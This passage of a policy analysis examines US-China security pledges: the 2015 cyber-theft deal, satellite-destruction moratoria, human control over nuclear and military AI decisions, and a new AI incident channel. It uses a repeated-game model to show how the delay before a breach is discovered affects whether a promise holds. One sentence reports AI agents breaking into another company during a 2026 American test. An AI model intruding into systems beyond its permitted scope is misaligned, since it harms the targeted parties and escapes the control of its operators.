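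The two governments set up a hotline and regular meetings between ministers, and agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime. Neither could inspect the other's hacking units, so American intelligence agencies and security companies checked compliance by studying break-ins and trying to work out who was responsible and what they wanted.

One of those companies, FireEye, published the best-known figures in *Red Line Drawn* (2016). The report examined 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served the Chinese state. Of the break-ins, 182 were in American networks. The monthly number of break-ins fell by about 90 percent in roughly two years.

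Chinese hacking began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, so their promise cannot have started the fall. American pressure may have started it, since the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014. In the summer of 2015 it also prepared sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi was also reorganising the PLA and fighting corruption, which made it harder for military hackers to steal for private clients. FireEye thought that American pressure, public exposure and Xi's reforms all played a part.

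Chinese hackers may also have become harder to catch. The Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally more skilled, took over much of the work from the PLA. FireEye could count only the break-ins that it or its customers noticed, so better hiding may explain part of the fall.

By 2018, American officials said that China was breaking the promise. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said so that November, although he believed the promise had made a real difference at first. In December the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a hacking campaign that reached more than 45 American technology companies.

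The pledge most likely reinforced a decline already under way and then lost its effect within about three years. Washington had begun a trade war with Beijing in 2018. China faced tariffs whether or not it restrained its hackers, so it had less to lose by letting the hacking resume.

### The moratorium on destructive missile tests

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites and created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules.

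More than 35 other countries have since made the same promise. On 7 December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine, with nine abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling on every country to do so. China and Russia voted against it. India, which had destroyed a satellite in 2019, abstained.

Chinese diplomats objected that the promise covers only tests. A country could keep it and still develop, build and use anti-satellite missiles, and the United States had already carried out the tests it needed. The objection is accurate, but China had also tested successfully in 2007, so a test ban would have limited China no more than it limited the United States.

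A destructive anti-satellite test is very hard to hide because military radars and telescopes track the fragments, and so do commercial companies that sell their data to anyone. The United States publicly blamed Russia for the 2021 test on the day it happened.

No missile is publicly known to have destroyed a satellite since then. The moratorium may explain only a little of this, because the United States last destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008 and China in 2007. Both have had good reason to stop, since debris threatens their own spacecraft. The pledge also does not cover weapons in orbit, so China's October 2026 test would not have broken it even if China had signed and the weapon had hit something.

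### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

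The United States and China agreed on no way to verify their promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders know, both countries have kept it, but it has not been tested much, because neither seems to have wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons. Chinese military writers had already warned against the idea. A promise to give up something either country wanted would be better evidence of whether such limits can last.

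The statement also covers only the final decision. It would allow China to build software that merges satellite and radar data into a single attack warning, and the United States to let AI recommend targets. A leader with five minutes to act on a machine's assessment would still have "human control" as Biden and Xi used the term.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026 and agreed that their governments should hold talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials met in September during trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Bessent called the meeting "very successful" in CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

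Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "communication channel for AI incidents" and an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House text is nearly identical, except that it uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" and sets the next exchange for "by November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

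The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum was still unsigned, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that China's statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

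The AI channel carries warnings but does not limit what either country may build or deploy. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described it as a direct line for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the two sides have not said publicly who will staff it or what should follow an alert. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

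### The November understanding on military action

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne quotes two versions of the agreement from that interview. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

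Under the wider promise, the United States could not let Golden Dome fire interceptors without a person's approval, and neither country could let software disconnect part of a military network. The narrower promise would probably allow both actions, because neither is obviously a "major military operation".

China's published account supports neither version. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Bessent may have described the private conversation accurately, but Beijing has not made a public commitment like the one it made in Lima. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's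 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

It is uncertain whether the AI Dialogue met in November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and on 17 November the talks were still due. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, which might count as the promised exchange, but neither government is known to have announced a separate meeting of officials.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026. AsiaOne reports that they are expected to discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side and the future of the trade truce. Nobody has announced an AI or military item for the agenda. In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could include the crisis memorandum, but Xinhua gave no date for the plan.

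### A game with more than one round

Two governments that deal with each other for years can keep a promise without trust, because each can later punish the other for breaking it. A repeated game shows when that threat is enough. The payoffs are invented, as in the one-round game of deploying or waiting.

In every round of the game, each country gets 10 if both show restraint. A country that cheats alone gets 12. Once the other side discovers the cheating, restraint ends for good and each gets 4 per round. If there were only one round, both would cheat.

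With more rounds, a government's choice depends on how much it cares about the future. Let *w* be the weight it puts on the next round. If *w* is 0.9, a payoff in the next round is worth 90 percent of the same payoff now. The weight is lower if leaders are impatient, expect to leave office soon, or think a war may end the arrangement.

Suppose cheating goes unseen for *k* rounds. The cheat gains 2 in each of those rounds and loses 6 in every later round. The weighted gains add up to 2(1 − *w*^*k*)/(1 − *w*) and the weighted losses to 6*w*^*k*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 6*w*^*k* is at least 2 − 2*w*^*k*, which requires *w*^*k* to be at least 0.25.

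| Rounds before discovery | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| Never discovered | No weight below 1 is enough |

Even an impatient government will keep a promise if its rival would notice a breach at once, but if discovery takes ten rounds of interaction, only a very patient government will keep it.

Slow discovery of cheating is more dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a government that gives the next round a weight of 0.9 comes to believe there is an even chance that war will break out before then and make the promise irrelevant. The weight falls to 0.45. The government will still keep its promise if cheating would be discovered after one round, but not if discovery would take two.

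A larger gain from cheating also makes restraint harder to sustain. If cheating alone were worth 20 instead of 12, the weight needed with discovery after one round would rise from 0.25 to about 0.63. A secret attack that might decide a war over Taiwan is much more tempting than stealing a blueprint. The required weight would rise by the same amount if cheating were still worth 12 but mutual restraint were worth only 7. The trade war may have weakened the 2015 pledge in this way, by making good relations with Washington less valuable to Beijing.

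Unlike the players in the model, real governments don't act in separate rounds, and they may disagree about whether anyone has cheated. The model also assumes that the victim will carry out its threat. When Washington discovered Chinese commercial hacking after 2015, it mostly responded by charging individuals it had little hope of arresting. A punishment that mild would have a much smaller effect than the model's drop from 10 to 4.

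### When an accident looks like cheating

The serious flaw in permanent punishment is that innocent events can look like breaches. Suppose each round carries a 5 percent chance that a fault or a criminal's attack convinces one side that the other has cheated. Restraint would then last 20 rounds on average, even if nobody cheated. If officials could clear up four of every five misunderstandings before anyone retaliated, restraint would last 100 rounds on average.

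Quick discovery also lets governments punish cheating briefly and return to restraint after a mistake. If cheating is discovered after one round, the cheat has gained 2, and suspending restraint for a single round makes it lose 6, discounted once. That loss is enough to deter any government that gives the next round at least one third the weight of the current one. If the cheating goes unseen for four rounds, the cheat gains up to 8, which is more than one round of punishment can take back.

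The AI incident channel and the military memorandum could clear up misunderstandings of this kind. During an American test in July 2026, AI agents broke into another company. If similar agents got into a Chinese power company, an early American warning might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack.

A warning has to reach someone who will answer it, but in two crises Beijing chose not to use the channels it had with Washington. In April 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, the American ambassador could not get Chinese officials to take calls for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary.

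A useful memorandum would therefore name officers on each side who are always on duty and are authorized to speak. It would set a time limit for acknowledging a message, perhaps 30 minutes, and require a test call every month. A missed test would be easy to notice, so the two sides would learn that the channel had stopped working before they needed it in a crisis.

Chinese officials have long objected that rules for handling crises encourage American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. American officials object that Beijing cuts off military talks to show displeasure, as it did after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, so the channel would be unavailable when they most needed it. Keeping the duty officers separate from ordinary military talks would help with the American objection but not with the Chinese one, which is about American forces operating near China at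 all.

### How soon a breach would come to light

The game suggests comparing possible limits by how long a breach would stay hidden. The weights below assume one-year rounds, so a breach discovered within a year counts as one round.

| Limit | What would reveal a breach | Likely delay | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No destruction of satellites | Debris that many countries can track | Hours to days | 0.25 at most |
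| No close approaches without notice | Changes in a satellite's orbit | Hours to days | 0.25 at most |
| No attacks on civilian infrastructure | The outage, then an investigation to find the culprit | Days to months | 0.25 at most |
| No hidden access to infrastructure | A search of the networks | Two years for Volt Typhoon | 0.50 |
| Human approval of major strikes | Perhaps nothing that outsiders can see | Perhaps never | No weight is enough |

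Besides the delay, intent and responsibility can be hard to establish. Everyone can agree that a satellite has been destroyed, but a close approach to one may be an inspection, a threat or a mistake. In cyberspace, investigators can find a hacker's tools without being able to prove who sent the hacker.

Fujimoto and Benz explain why older arms control agreements were easier to verify. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from their warheads. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI, and methods for studying a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to settle an argument between rival experts.

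The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed even though it had included physical inspections. Those inspections ended in 2001, the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, and Washington withdrew in 2019. Even good evidence of cheating, which gives a government grounds to act, does not make the other side comply.

### A promise not to destroy satellites

The easiest new limit would be a joint promise not to destroy any object in orbit, whether with a missile from the ground or a weapon already in space. It would close the gap in the American moratorium that China's October test exposed. Governments could make an exception for a falling satellite carrying dangerous fuel, if they gave notice and hit it low enough for the debris to burn up quickly.

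The promise would not have to block tests of Golden Dome's interceptors, though Washington might worry that it would. The interceptors aim at missiles, which fall back to Earth without entering orbit, so tests against missiles could stay legal. But those tests would also teach engineers a good deal about hitting satellites.

Beijing would object again that a promise about debris would let the United States keep its weapons, and might see the promise as a way for Washington to avoid the draft treaty on weapons in orbit. But China could keep its weapons too, and both countries would benefit from cleaner orbits without having to admit inspectors.

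A promise not to destroy satellites would probably last in peacetime, but it would not cover jamming. A commander who thought that destroying four warning satellites would win a war might also break it, even if the debris quickly revealed the attack.

### Notice before a close approach

A rule about close approaches would have to deal with satellites that do no harm until the last few minutes. At 10 metres a second, a satellite would take about 17 minutes to arrive from 10 kilometres away and about two hours and 47 minutes from 100 kilometres. The longer warning is enough time to call the other side and move the target.

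A general rule keeping satellites at least 100 kilometres apart would be unworkable in geostationary orbit. Operators there often keep a satellite within a slot a tenth of a degree wide, or about 74 kilometres, and several satellites may share one slot. A narrower rule could cover a short list of missile-warning and nuclear communication satellites. Each country would give a day's notice before bringing a manoeuvring satellite within 100 kilometres of one on the list, and would explain any emergency approach.

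Advance notice would make inspections less useful to both militaries. American surveillance satellites regularly inspect Chinese ones, and a warning would let China switch off or hide whatever it did not want seen. China would face the same problem with its own inspections, and might suspect that the United States would list dozens of ordinary military satellites to keep Chinese spacecraft away. The list would also show each side which of the other's satellites matter most in a nuclear war. Most of these are already well known, but some newer ones do several jobs.

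Other countries and companies could check the distances between satellites, which would make it harder to lie about a breach. Advance notice would help more than a ban because outsiders could not verify the operator's intention. A government that had received notice and then saw the satellite follow its announced path would have less reason to panic.

The two countries have some experience with satellite collision warnings. In December 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. The United States replied that it had not seen a significant risk of collision and that China had not contacted it about one. In October 2025, a NASA official said that China had for the first time warned the agency of a possible collision and offered to move its own satellite. Regular warnings between civilian operators would be a good test of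 whether warnings between the two militaries could work.

### Keeping power and water networks off limits

The United States and China have both accepted a norm against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in ways that break international law. It is one of the voluntary norms for cyberspace that experts from 20 countries, including these two, agreed on at the United Nations in 2015. The experts set up no way to check whether governments follow the norms.

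A bilateral promise could be more precise. Each country would publish a short list of networks that its rival must not disrupt, such as civilian power, drinking water, hospitals and the systems that control nuclear weapons. Within 30 days of an outage, the victim would hand over technical evidence and the accused government would have to reply. Officials could build on the 2015 pledge on commercial theft, which included a similar duty to answer requests.

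One limit would forbid attacks on listed networks but not hidden access to them, as would the pledges that Gompert and Saunders propose. A stronger version would require both sides to withdraw from those networks. A breach of it might stay hidden for years, so both sides would have to give more weight to future consequences for restraint to last.

Beijing denies that its hackers are in American infrastructure, so it could hardly promise to remove them without admitting they were there. It also rejects most American evidence as political, and would object to a procedure that relied on American companies for much of the proof. Washington would object that China could sign and leave its hackers in place, while American lawyers made Cyber Command comply. Some American planners would also want to keep access to Chinese power grids so they could retaliate.

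Nuclear command networks are the best place to begin, with a promise by both countries not to disrupt them. Spying on these networks may be valuable, but each side loses if the other thinks an intruder is about to disable its weapons. The victim would also notice an outage at once. The promise could cover any disruption without addressing who is already inside the networks, so neither government would have to admit anything.

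Repairing civilian networks faster would make a promise not to attack them easier to keep, because an attacker would gain less. In the game with a two-round delay, cutting the payoff from cheating while the other side complies from 12 to 10.5 lowers the weight a player must place on future payoffs from 0.5 to about 0.28.

### Showing that a person approved a strike

The November understanding is the hardest of the four to check, because outsiders cannot see whether an officer or a program ordered a strike. Speed can sometimes reveal a breach, since nobody could weigh a decision to fire within two seconds of an attack. But a strike ten minutes later might come from a thoughtful commander, from one who pressed a button without reading the screen, or from a program set to delay.

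Electronic records could provide some evidence after a strike. A command post could record who approved each major strike, when, and what information that person saw. It would then send the other country a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the record. The hash does not reveal the record, but it would no longer match if someone altered the record later. If the strike was disputed, the command post's government could release the record, and the other country could use the hash to check that it had not changed.

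This method would catch someone who rewrote the record, but not someone who falsified it from the start or used a second system that kept no records. A real approval could also be worthless if the officer had only seconds to decide. Neither military is likely to send its enemy even a coded message about each strike during a war, since the timing alone might reveal something. The method would be more useful for exercises or for a single peacetime incident that both governments wanted to contain.

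More simply, each government could publish a list of actions that always require approval by a named official. The list might start with the use of nuclear weapons, attacks on the other's satellites, and strikes on the other's territory. Both could explain in the AI Dialogue how they train those officials and how much time the officials normally have to decide. This would fit talks the two countries already plan, since Bessent has said he expects to exchange good practice on keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

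Washington would find it hard to accept a rule requiring human approval before weapons fire, because a boost-phase missile interceptor may have to fire before anyone can approve it. An exception for shooting down incoming missiles would solve this, but Beijing would see that interceptors in orbit could also attack satellites. The exception would therefore have to apply only when the target is a missile, rather than exempt the interceptors from the rule altogether.

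Beijing may prefer vaguer wording. In 2018, it told a UN meeting that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would hardly cover a weapon with an off switch. The PLA also treats secrecy about its command system as protection against a stronger enemy. It would be reluctant to tell American officials who approves a strike, because that person would become a target.

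Fear of being caught will not make either government keep a promise to require human approval. The promise could still last if both governments want it for their own reasons, as they seem to in the nuclear case. A leader who lets software start a major attack risks a war that nobody chose, and officers have an interest in keeping the decision themselves. These reasons are strongest for nuclear weapons and weakest for defences that must react within seconds. A published list of decisions that require human approval would at least give an American or Chinese officer something to cite if a superior proposes leaving one to a machine.
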